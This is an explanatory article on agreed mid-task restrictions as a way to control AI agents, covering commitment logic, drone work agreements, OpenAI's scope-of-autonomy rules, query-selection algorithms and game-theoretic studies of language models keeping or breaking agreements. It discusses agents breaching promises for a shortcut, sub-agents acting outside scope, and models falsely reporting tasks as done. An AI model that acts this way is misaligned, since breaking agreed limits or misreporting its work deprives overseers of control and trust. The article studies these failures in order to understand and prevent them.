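# Restrictions Agreed Mid-Task Between AI Agents and Human Teammates as a Means of Control

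## What is a restriction agreed during a task, and how does it differ from a fixed rule?

A negotiated restriction is a limit on an AI agent's methods, tools or data that the agent and a person agree on during a task. An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answer questions. The usual alternative is a fixed rule, which a developer, employer or user sets before the task without the agent's input. Agreeing on a limit during the task involves less guesswork than writing a rule in advance, because the agent and the person can already see the risk, but the limit may then depend entirely on the agent doing what it agreed to do.

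Researchers have studied agreements between software agents since about 1980, but have studied agreements between agents and people less. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) count poorly managed authority and commitments among five main problems of current systems. They want users to be able to constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action.

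Take a company that has asked an agent to clear old records out of its database. At midday the agent is about to start on the production tables, the ones the company's live software depends on, when its human teammate realises that nobody has checked the latest backup. If the backup is faulty, a mistaken deletion is permanent. They settle the matter in two messages: the agent will write to no production table until the teammate has checked the backup. (Deleting a record counts as a write.)

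### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists would call this agreement a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) defines a commitment as four parts, $\langle A, y, \varphi, \alpha \rangle$: agent $A$ (the debtor) owes $y$ (the creditor) the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds. In the database case, the agent is the debtor and the teammate is the creditor. The condition is that the backup is still unchecked, and the action is to leave the production tables alone. A breach is any act or omission that violates the agreement, whether or not the agent meant it.

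The wording of the condition can determine whether the agent has committed to wait. In the standard logic of commitments, "Once you've checked the backup, I'll delete the old records" does not commit the agent to wait for the check, though most people would take it as a promise to do so. The computer scientist Munindar Singh explains in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a commitment carries no presumption about whether its condition or its content comes true first. An agent that deleted the records at five past twelve, before the check, would therefore have fulfilled its commitment early. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) deals with this by writing the order into the content, which makes the debtor answerable for it. In the midday agreement, the word "until" sets that order.

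Other definitions have different parts. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, has a debtor, a creditor and a condition to bring about, but his fourth part is a context group, the organisation whose norms apply and which settles disputes. In the database example, the context group would be the company, and somebody there may have to decide whether a temporary table on the production server counts as a production table. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, add a time window and a term for release. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) goes further, with fields for the deadline, the evidence of performance and the remedy. Two colleagues in a chat will rarely specify all of these, and they can later disagree about whatever they leave out.

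The midday agreement is a prohibition, a commitment not to do something in given circumstances. An obligation is a commitment to do something. For example, the agent might also have agreed to send the teammate a list of the tables it meant to clear. Researchers classify prohibitions differently. *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts*, by Gao and Singh, lists them as a separate type from commitments, whereas Singh had earlier defined a taboo as a commitment to not-$p$ that every member of a group holds and none can cancel.

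For control, the practical difference between an obligation and a prohibition is how each ends. An agent completes an obligation by doing the required action, and the list in the teammate's inbox proves that it did. No single act completes a prohibition on writes, and one write at any time breaks it, so proving compliance requires a full record of the period with no such write in it. An agent could keep every prohibition by doing nothing, but it would not get any records cleared.

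### Rules, instructions and announced plans

The company could have got the same behaviour from a line in the agent's configuration forbidding writes to production without a checked backup. This fixed rule differs from the midday agreement in its origin. Singh points out that one can trace a commitment back to something the debtor itself communicated, while a designer can insert an obligation by fiat. The difference matters in practice when the agent knows something the teammate does not. For example, the agent may have seen that its cleanup script also writes to a log table in production, and it can raise that before agreeing. It has no such opportunity with a rule written last month, but that rule applies even on days when nobody thinks of the backup at midday.

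Software can block breaches of either a fixed rule or an agreement made during a task, but neither necessarily has that protection. Singh uses the term regimentation for designs in which software prevents violations outright, and he thinks they generally remove the need to model commitments at all. The teammate could regiment the midday agreement by withdrawing the agent's write permission until the check is done. A fixed rule may be only a sentence in the agent's starting instructions, which can no more physically prevent a breach than a promise in chat can. Comparing a promise with a rule enforced by a permission system therefore mostly measures the effect of the permission system.

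An instruction is closer to an agreement. Suppose the teammate types "no production writes until I've checked the backup" and the agent carries on without replying. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language-model agents in which a request creates no responsibility to perform until the receiving agent accepts it, so the agent would have no duty yet. That convention is sensible between equals but odd for a company's own software, which people expect to obey. In Singh's account, which fits the workplace better, an order presupposes that the hearer is already committed to doing as told, and a successful order creates a specific commitment. An unanswered instruction may well bind the agent, then, but the teammate still has no sign that the agent understood it, and the agent has had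 no occasion to object.

Announcing a plan does not commit an agent to it. An agent that says it will start with the archive tables and leave production for later has described its intentions and may change them. Tang and colleagues therefore don't count this kind of running narration as a commitment, nor do they count statements of ability ("I can set reminders"). An agent can also be committed to something it does not plan to do. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger but cannot be planning to board them all. Plans and commitments are harder to tell apart in chat than in theory, since "I'll hold off on production for now" could be either a plan or a promise, and a teammate who means to rely on it should ask which.

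### From contract nets to language models

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, had computers in a network share out work by negotiation. A machine with a task announced it, eligible machines sent bids, and the announcer awarded the contract, so agreement came from mutual selection. In his simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, the award message specified the sensors the contractor had to use, which is an agreed limit on means. Smith designed his machines to cooperate, so he did not need to ask what would hold them to a contract. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described a single agent's commitment by the conditions under which the agent may drop a goal. A 1994 summary, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives the central rule that the agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

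That rule suits intentions but is too weak for promises, because an agent that wrongly came to believe the teammate had checked the backup would be free to write. In 1999 Singh treated commitment as a social relation that can't be reduced to anyone's beliefs and whose fulfilment depends on the state of the world. Dang, Shrotri and Huhns built on this in *Distributed Coordination of an Agent Society Based on Obligations and Commitments*, with commitments that agents negotiate and that can be added while work is under way. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues gave teams of language-model agents explicit commitments with defined stages. The teams beat other coordination methods by up to 18.7 points in task performance and gained 10.2 points on a score for reporting failures, recovering from them and completing the work. Those tests involved only agents and measured coordination, not whether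 an agent will keep to a restriction that gets in its way.

Language models brought a difficulty that the older theory did not face. The software developer Simon Willison defines the term in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that continues a text. Willison's guide *How coding agents work* explains that the model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, sends it the whole conversation each time. The model returns more text. If the text includes a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

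When the model makes the midday promise, "Agreed, no production writes until you've checked the backup," the harness adds that sentence to the conversation. Forty minutes later, with the sentence still in its input, the model produces a command that deletes records from a production table. The harness recognises a tool request and executes it. Unless someone has programmed a check, no step in this loop compares the command with the promise, so the promise can change what happens only by making the model less likely to produce the command.

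Even then, the restriction can influence the model only while it remains in the text the model can see. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and recalls details less accurately as that text grows. A common way to free up space is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Compaction can drop details whose importance appears only later, and could easily drop a one-line restriction that sits among hours of database output. Keeping notes in a file outside the conversation helps, provided the agent reads them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a fact permanently once someone entered it. A language model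 can do this only through retraining.

Tang and colleagues tested whether models promise things their software can't do. They gave models 293 scripted requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," with no live users. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again. There, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by promising something that nothing could carry out or by reporting something as done when they had not done it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. An agent's promise to obey a prohibition can also be empty, even though refraining needs no tool. If the backup check slips to the next morning and a new session picks up the job without yesterday's conversation, nothing carries the promise over, so for the second day it was empty from the moment the agent made it.

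### The stages of an agreement, and where each can fail

An agreed restriction starts with a proposal, and the simplest failure is that nobody proposes one because nobody has noticed the risk. A vague proposal is nearly as bad. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* recognises no commitment until the other side accepts, however far the negotiation has gone. This is a problem mid-task, because the agent can delete many records before the other side answers. Acceptance fails when the parties have agreed to different things, and Bădică and colleagues note that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to reduce. The agreement may also be part of a wider scope of autonomy, meaning the sub-goals, side effects and pause points within which the agent may act without asking again.

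Somebody then has to record the terms. A chat message is a weak record because compaction may remove it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software directing an agent keep outstanding commitments alongside the state of the work. Nguyen and colleagues give each delegation an identifier and a version number so that both sides can tell which terms are in force. Even with the terms on record, the agent may breach them as it works. It may lose track of the restriction, run a script without recognising that the script writes to production, or decide that finishing the job matters more than the restriction.

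At the checking stage, the agent's own report is not enough. Singh observes that a debtor can create a commitment, and sometimes cancel one, just by speaking, but generally cannot fulfil one that way. He also distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. "Until you have checked the backup" differs from "until I believe you have checked it" in the same way, and only the first protects the company from an agent that misreads a message. A check fails if the log is incomplete or if the agent can edit it.

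Agreements also change and end, and the midday agreement makes poor provision for both. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant quotes a price. If the customer does not pay within ten units of time, the merchant's commitment expires. If the customer pays and the goods do not ship within five more, the merchant has violated it. The database agreement has no time limit, so if the teammate goes home without checking the backup, the prohibition stays in force and the job stalls. Adding "or until five o'clock" helps only if the parties also say whether the agent may then write or must stop. Parties can also lose old terms by accident when they revise an agreement. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* describes parties who reschedule a job and leave out the payment. A colleague may also tell the agent that the teammate no longer minds. *Who May Release an Agent's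 Promise?* treats this as a reason to ask the teammate and not as a release, which is the creditor's own act of freeing the debtor.

Two questions remain for evidence to answer. The first is whether language-model agents can keep such agreements over long tasks and in cases where breaking one would get the work done sooner. The second is when an agreement made during a task controls an agent better than a rule the company fixed beforehand. Evidence that agents keep their agreements would not settle the second question, because the company might still be safer with a fixed rule if the agreements came too late or covered too little.

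## How do a person and an agent agree on a restriction while the work is under way?

To agree on a restriction during a task, the person or the agent has to propose it, the other has to answer, and the result has to reach the part of the agent that selects its actions. Robotics researchers built message systems for this before language-model agents were common. One AI developer has written a procedure it wants its models to follow, and planning researchers have worked out how an agent can choose which questions to ask a busy person. The evidence in all these areas is thin, consisting of prototypes, simulations, a statement of intended behaviour and expert opinion.

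### Work agreements

Engineers who team people with robots call such a limit a work agreement. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, looked for the smallest set of concepts that could express one. Their set includes the debtor, creditor, condition and required action of any commitment, and adds a lifespan and an acceptance. The midday agreement about the database had no lifespan. The researchers implemented the framework in TRADR, a project on robots for disaster response. The robot adapted its teamwork as intended, and the tests led them to refine the framework. These results are evidence that an agreement can steer a robot, but they do not by themselves show that the team did better than it would have under standing orders.

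At TNO, a Dutch research institute, van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) made work agreements the core of a software layer between a base commander and a swarm of surveillance drones. They wanted the commander to direct the drones while the drones kept planning their own flights. An agreement does this by limiting what a drone may do without dictating what it does. It is also voluntary, because the drone's software may turn it down. The group contrasts agreements, which hold between two parties like a contract, with policies, which apply to a whole set of actors like a law. Such policies are close to fixed rules.

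Every message in the system has a label for what its sender is doing. To keep drone 3 away from a village, for example, the commander sends a message labelled "propose", and the drone answers with "accept" or "reject". An accepted agreement takes effect only when its condition holds. The drone must then fulfil it before the deadline, or the agreement counts as violated.

Van Diggelen and colleagues defend letting a drone refuse orders, though this may seem to weaken control. Their example is an order to fly back to the command post. The battery may be too low for the trip, the route may be under hostile fire, or the drone may be halfway through taking photographs the commander asked for earlier. In such cases they would rather the drone raised the problem than tried and failed. The database agent that knows its script writes to the log table should likewise object before it agrees. The group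 concedes that nobody has yet defined exactly what a "soft" order of this kind means.

The TNO group uses semantic anchors to make an accepted agreement change what the drone does. These are pieces of code that translate the terms of the agreement into the agent's own variables. In the simplest example, a program turns left, turns right and moves straight in an endless loop. A human teammate wants to prohibit left turns, but the original program has no way to skip them. A developer therefore changes the first line to "if `tl_permitted` then turn left" and adds an anchor that sets `tl_permitted` to false when the prohibition takes effect. In a second version, the system steers by a map of how desirable each position is, and the anchor lowers the scores of positions on the left. This discourages left turns without ruling them out.

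As the left-turn example shows, people negotiating this way can agree mid-task only on restrictions for which somebody has built a switch. A teammate can restrict a language model in ways no developer foresaw, because the model can respond to the words themselves. However, Van Diggelen and colleagues left open how to anchor agreements in neural networks, where no single element stands for "left turn". For now, the database teammate can choose between a flexible agreement that no switch enforces and a firm one that covers only what the permission system can express.

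The group built its prototype in a simulator, where drones watched a military compound. An avatar took spoken and typed requests from the commander and could set up work agreements with the drones, while the screens stayed nearly empty until a problem arose. The researchers reported no measurements and left validation methods to future work. Their analysis of other missions is still useful for understanding when terms can be agreed. Underwater drones that hunt for sea mines can barely communicate, so the crew has to settle terms before launch and make them cover unexpected events. A soldier and a ground robot searching one house after another can revise their terms between houses. The database job is more like the house search, since the agent can stop between tables and send a message.

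### The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a section titled "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). The section has root authority, the highest level, so no developer or user can override it. The company reasons that an assistant can't practically confirm every step of a long job and must sometimes act alone, but only within limits that it and the user both understand. A scope lists sub-goals, pause points, and acceptable side effects, such as money spent or data used.

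A product's design can set the scope in advance, as when a user switches on an option that lets a coding assistant apply its changes directly. For complex tasks, the assistant can instead negotiate the scope with the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant replies with a list of terms: non-stop flights (an assumption) on those dates, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, ground transport, a total budget of $4,000, the saved account for every booking, and all reservations made within 24 hours. It then asks for corrections and permission to begin.

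The user never mentioned a budget. The assistant supplied the $4,000 ceiling, the preference for non-stop flights and the deadline, so it drafted several of its own restrictions and left the user to spot a bad one. This is sensible because correcting a list takes less effort than writing one. But a user who skims the list and types "fine" has authorised up to $4,000 of spending without thinking about it.

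OpenAI wants a semi-structured record of the terms, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit them. Its sample record, `ScopeOfAutonomy`, has the fields `allowed_tools`, `latest_time`, `max_cost`, `tool_constraints` and `additional_details`, which holds anything else as free text. For the database job, the allowed tool would be the database client, the latest time might be five o'clock, and the tool constraint would be a ban on writes to production tables. But no field is designed for the condition "until the teammate has checked the backup", which was the reason for negotiating at midday. It would probably end up in the free text, where a language model can read it but ordinary software can't easily enforce it.

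Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. If the teammate goes home without checking the backup, at five o'clock the agent loses its authority to act, and the records are safe until morning.

The assistant must keep to the scope even when stepping outside it seems best for the user. If it can't finish the job within the scope, or if a wider one would give much better results, it must tell the user and ask. Certain high-risk activities, including hacking, deception and starting sub-agents (agents that take over part of the work), need explicit authorisation. The assistant must make sure that its sub-agents, and any that they start in turn, work under the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Otherwise, the database agent could keep to its scope while one of its sub-agents deleted the production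 records.

In the Spec, OpenAI ranks the messages in a conversation by authority, and the assistant's own messages have none. When the agent writes that it will leave production alone, that commitment is therefore binding because of the rule about scopes and the user's approval. If the teammate replies "Yes, no production writes until I've checked the backup" instead of just "OK", the terms also appear in a message that has authority of its own.

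All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully do so. OpenAI published a reorganised Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, emphasises good judgement in situations that instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, but he picked out two changes that affect agreed limits. One is a new note that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The other moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. That rule is the main protection for whatever the two parties forgot to discuss, so a user in a hurry could waive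 more than they realise.

Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A developer who takes the second approach relies more on the model's disposition to respect a limit than on a clause that defines that limit.

### Choosing what to ask

The London assistant had to decide which details to confirm. OpenAI's guidance on this is general: a scope should settle the most consequential uncertainties and spare the user needless questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, had already published an algorithm for a simplified form of the problem in 2018. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Munindar Singh who defined commitments.)

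In one design, the agent has a goal and a list of features of its surroundings that its actions might change. Some features are known to be free, which means the agent may change them, and others are known to be locked, which means it must never change them. The rest are unknown because the person has said nothing about them, and the agent treats each one as locked until the person frees it.

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. The other good routes all go through a closed door, and two of them also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot doesn't know which of these changes its owner would mind.

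The robot begins by looking for the best plan that changes only free features. Zhang and colleagues compute it by choosing $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ (with later times counting for less), to solve

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. The solution must have $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed, and a further constraint keeps $x$ consistent with how actions lead from one state to the next. If a solution exists, the robot has a safe plan before it has asked anything, though perhaps a slow one.

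The robot then works out which permissions could improve on that plan. It plans as if every unknown feature were free and notes which ones the plan changes. It locks some of those, plans again, and repeats this until it has tried every combination of the features its plans would change. It takes the carpet route when everything is free, and moves a box and opens the door when the carpet is locked. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting plans "dominating policies." None of these plans would change the office's other box and other door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

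The last step is to choose the question. Suppose the person will answer a single query about $k$ features. Let $Q$ be the features the agent asks about and $C$ the features the person would in fact allow. After the answer, the agent may change only what lies in both sets, besides the features it already knew to be free. Write $u(Q,C)$ for the value of its best plan at that point. The maximum regret of a query is the most that the agent could lose by asking $Q$ when some other query $Q'$ of the same size would have served it better:

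$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',\,C}\;\bigl[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\bigr].$$

The agent asks the query with the smallest maximum regret, which doesn't require estimating how likely the person is to say yes.

The method fits the database job at midday. The teammate has proposed a ban on production writes until the backup check. The archive tables are free, so the agent can clear them in the meantime, but the production records are locked. The agent doesn't know whether it may add entries to the production log table, create a temporary table on the production server, pause a reporting job that reads the archive, or restart the live server. Suppose clearing the archive takes one hour if the agent may use both the log table and the temporary table, two hours with the log table alone, three hours with only the reporting job paused, and six hours with none of these. Restarting the server wouldn't save time, so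 the agent drops that option. The teammate is busy and will answer one message about two items.

| The agent asks about | Worst case for that query | Time after the answer | Time after the best other query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log table and temporary table | Teammate would allow only pausing the reporting job | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Log table and reporting job | Teammate would allow the log table and the temporary table | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
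| Temporary table and reporting job | Teammate would allow the log table and the temporary table, but not pausing the job | 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |

An eager agent would request the two permissions that its fastest plan needs, the log table and the temporary table. If the teammate refuses the log table, permission for the temporary table is useless and the agent needs six hours. The algorithm picks the log table and the reporting job, because asking about those two can lose the agent at most one hour. Zhang and colleagues give an abstract example in which a standard greedy method makes the same mistake as the eager agent. If the teammate allows the log entries but wants the reporting job left running, the agent needs two hours, and the restriction becomes "no production writes, except to the log table, until I've checked the backup".

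The researchers tested the algorithm without human participants, on a simulated robot that crossed a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. In each of 1,500 trials, the robot could ask one query before it moved. The algorithm always matched an exhaustive search for the best query and scaled better as queries grew longer. The greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell behind as the number rose, but every method found good queries when the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets. Careful selection therefore helps most when an agent has many relevant uncertainties and a person has time to address only some of them.

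A badly chosen question can't make the agent unsafe, which is the method's most attractive property for control. Such a question wastes the person's answer, but the agent still changes only what the person has allowed it to change. That guarantee depends on the agent knowing the full consequences of its actions, which Zhang and colleagues assume. A language-model agent may not know that its script writes to the log table. It would then leave the table out of its unknown features, and would neither ask about it nor avoid it. The main version of the method also assumes that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about another, but a teammate who forbids log entries would probably forbid a temporary table too.

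People often attach conditions to their answers. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension for features that the agent may change if it restores them by the end, such as a door that it may open but must close again. "You can pause the reporting job if it's running again by six" is one such condition. Sometimes the agent starts with no plan that it knows is safe, for example because every way of clearing the archive writes something to production. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. If none exists, the agent has a good reason to hand the job back.

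### The cost in attention

Agreeing on restrictions mid-task takes up people's time, which delegating the work was supposed to save. In their November 2026 report for the research community around AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, Mirsky and colleagues observe that users often specify the result they want far more clearly than who may decide what along the way. In their example, a personal assistant reorganising somebody's week can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. If it asks too often, it stops being useful, but if it asks too rarely, it will eventually do something the user would have forbidden. Frequent requests may also lead people to approve them without reading.

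Mirsky and colleagues point out that referring a decision to a person is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. A teammate who has never heard of the reporting job can't judge whether pausing it is harmless. The agent therefore needs to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control, and to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. Mirsky and colleagues recommend drawing on older research into transfer of control, which weighs the quality of a decision against the delay and the effort of coordinating.

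In the database case, the right choice depends on what the agent is doing when it asks. If it is clearing the archive, it can start on the six-hour plan at once and switch to a faster one when the teammate replies, so a slow answer only delays the work. If it is already deleting production records when the doubt about the backup comes up, continuing while it waits could permanently destroy data, so it should stop before asking, even if the question turns out to be unnecessary.

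Experts on human-AI teams also want some limits that nobody has to negotiate. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, drew up 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then revised them after a study with 10 more experts. The workshop participants expected people to constrain an agent through conversation, and noted that control passes back and forth during a task and needs a proper handover each time. They wanted the agent to check with the user when it was unsure, for instance about whether a food was gluten-free, but not to explain every click. But they wanted to ban the agent from making payments or changing files. Such a ban saves the user from answering questions, but it would also rule out the London booking and the database cleanup.

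The 10 later experts rated the guidelines against imagined failures of a coding, legal, health or travel assistant, so their ratings are opinions rather than observations of teamwork. They found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but were less sure about travel, which they saw as a one-off transaction. One of them asked, "Who is the team here?" Time spent negotiating is more useful when the terms can be reused. A traveller who spends five minutes agreeing terms uses them for one trip, while the database teammate can reuse the exception for the log table at next month's cleanup if somebody has recorded it. However, Yurrita and colleagues note that current language-model systems rely on predefined workflows and static roles, which leaves little room for people to change the terms once the work has begun.

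## What could make an agent keep an agreement that costs it something?

Clear terms do not help much if the agent does better by breaking them. Game theorists study this problem by assigning each side a payoff for every outcome and working out what each side would do to increase its own payoff. For an AI agent, the payoff stands for whatever its behaviour tends to maximise, such as a score for finishing the task.

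### The access game

A person is deciding whether to give an agent wider access to a system. The agent has agreed not to take a certain shortcut once it has access. If the person refuses, both sides get 0. If the person grants access and the agent keeps the agreement, the extra work is worth 5 to each. If the agent takes the shortcut, it gains 3 more and the person loses 8.

| Outcome | Person | Agent |
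|---|---|---|
| Person refuses access | 0 | 0 |
| Person grants access, agent keeps the agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Person grants access, agent takes the shortcut | −3 | 8 |

Once it has access, an agent that maximises its payoff takes the shortcut, because 8 is more than 5. The person can work this out beforehand and refuses access, because 0 is better than −3. Both end up with nothing, although both would have preferred the outcome worth 5.

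A promise does not change the agent's incentives if it is cheap talk, meaning a message that takes no sacrifice to send and binds nobody. An agent that planned to take the shortcut would make the same promise as one that didn't, so the person learns nothing from hearing it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, excludes cheap talk because defecting is still the best choice whatever the players have said.

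They also exclude arrangements in which one player commits to a strategy in advance and the other sees it. Excluding them makes sense for the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the uncommitted player would still defect. But in the access game only the agent is tempted to defect, so if it could visibly bind itself to the agreement, the person would grant access and both would get 5.

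### Penalties and repeated dealings

Suppose the agent loses an amount $F$ whenever someone detects a breach, which happens with probability $q$. Taking the shortcut then yields $8-qF$ on average, so the agent does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

$$8-qF\le 5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad F\ge \frac{3}{q}.$$

A penalty of 3 is enough if the person catches every breach, but it has to be 60 if the person catches only one in twenty. The person's loss of 8 does not appear in the formula, because deterrence depends on what the agent gains. A small penalty can therefore deter even a very harmful shortcut, if the shortcut saves the agent little and somebody is likely to notice it.

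The prospect of more work can replace the penalty. Suppose that after each job there is a probability $\delta$ of another on the same terms, and that the person never grants access again after a breach. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. An agent that always keeps the agreement can expect $5+5\delta+5\delta^2+\dots=5/(1-\delta)$ in total, while one that breaches gets 8 and then nothing. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

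$$\frac{5}{1-\delta}\ge 8,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{3}{8}=0.375.$$

At that threshold, the agent can expect an average of 0.6 further jobs, which are worth 3 in total, the same as the gain from the shortcut. If the person notices only a fraction $q$ of breaches, the threshold rises to $3/(3+5q)$. If the person notices one breach in ten, $\delta$ must be about 0.86, which corresponds to an average of six further jobs.

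This works only if the agent does not know which job is the last. If it knew, it would take the shortcut on that job because it would have no future access to lose, so the person would refuse. The agent would then have no future access to lose on the job before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job.

### Contracts that transfer reward

The two sides could also agree that the agent will pay the person an amount $t$ if it takes the shortcut. If it does, the agent gets $8-t$ and the person gets $-3+t$. Any $t$ above 3 removes the temptation. At $t=8$, the person gets 5 whatever the agent does, so they no longer need to trust it.

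*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to increase their own numerical rewards. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that specifies how much reward moves between the agents for each situation and set of actions. The other agents can veto it, in which case they all play the original game. If they accept, the transfers happen automatically. The transfers add up to zero, so a contract redistributes reward without creating any. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract can transfer enough reward from a defector to the other player that defecting no longer benefits the defector.

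Their main theorem is that, with such contracts available, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only its own strategy, at any point the game might reach. In the access game, the total is 10 if the agent keeps the agreement, 5 if it breaches and 0 if the person refuses access, so in theory the person grants access and the agent keeps the agreement. The theorem assumes that the players can observe the whole state of the game and that the possible contracts include the transfers they need. An unseen write to a production table would violate the first assumption. In a later version of the paper, Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested the method on single-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource.

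The theorem guarantees a large total but not a fair division of it. Since only one agent makes a proposal, that agent can claim almost all the gain. In the access game, an agent that makes the proposal could demand a payment of 5 for keeping to the restriction. It would then get 10 and the person would get 0, the same as the person would get by refusing.

This framework also doesn't define a breach of contract. The contract sets a payment for each action, so an agent that takes the shortcut and pays has complied. Suppose the shortcut gained the agent 12 instead of 3. The total would be 14 with the shortcut and 10 without it, so in equilibrium the agent would take the shortcut and pay. Two companies might be happy with that, but a teammate who bans production writes until the backup check is normally ruling them out altogether, and would not expect the agent to weigh the ban against a fee.

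### How language models respond

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested versions of these remedies on six language-model players, with no human participants. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games in which players who each follow their self-interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Every line-up played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

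The researchers compared four mechanisms with the plain games:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again and again and saw the last three rounds. The chance of another round was 0.8.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player could hand its decision to a mediator that followed a published rule and took account of who else had done so.
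- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, and the players chose one by vote. The table shows averages over all four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | Average over four games | Average after selection | Points in the trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
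| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 4.6 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 9.3 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – | 8.0 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – | 6.6 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 8.8 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 8.7 |

The selection column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones, as they might if customers chose agents by results. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperative models.

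The trust game is the closest to the access game. One player decides whether to entrust a further $4 to a partner whose business quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 4 points if both defect and 10 if both cooperate. Contracts scored best overall, but repetition scored slightly higher in this game, perhaps partly because the models had trouble writing this contract. Claude's proposals made cooperation a stable outcome 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. A person deciding how much access to give an agent might therefore do as well with a series of small grants as with a carefully drafted contract.

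Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show whether the models will cooperate or defect. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts did well because they state the changed incentives outright, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's record. He also cautions that the scores compare particular implementations, and that others might produce a different ranking.

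The low scores in the plain games are less alarming for an AI teammate than they look, because the researchers had told the models to pursue their own points. The contract payments were binding, so the high scores for contracts show that models respond to incentives. Those scores are less reassuring than they look because they don't measure how often models keep a promise that nothing enforces.

### The case for keeping a promise without a penalty

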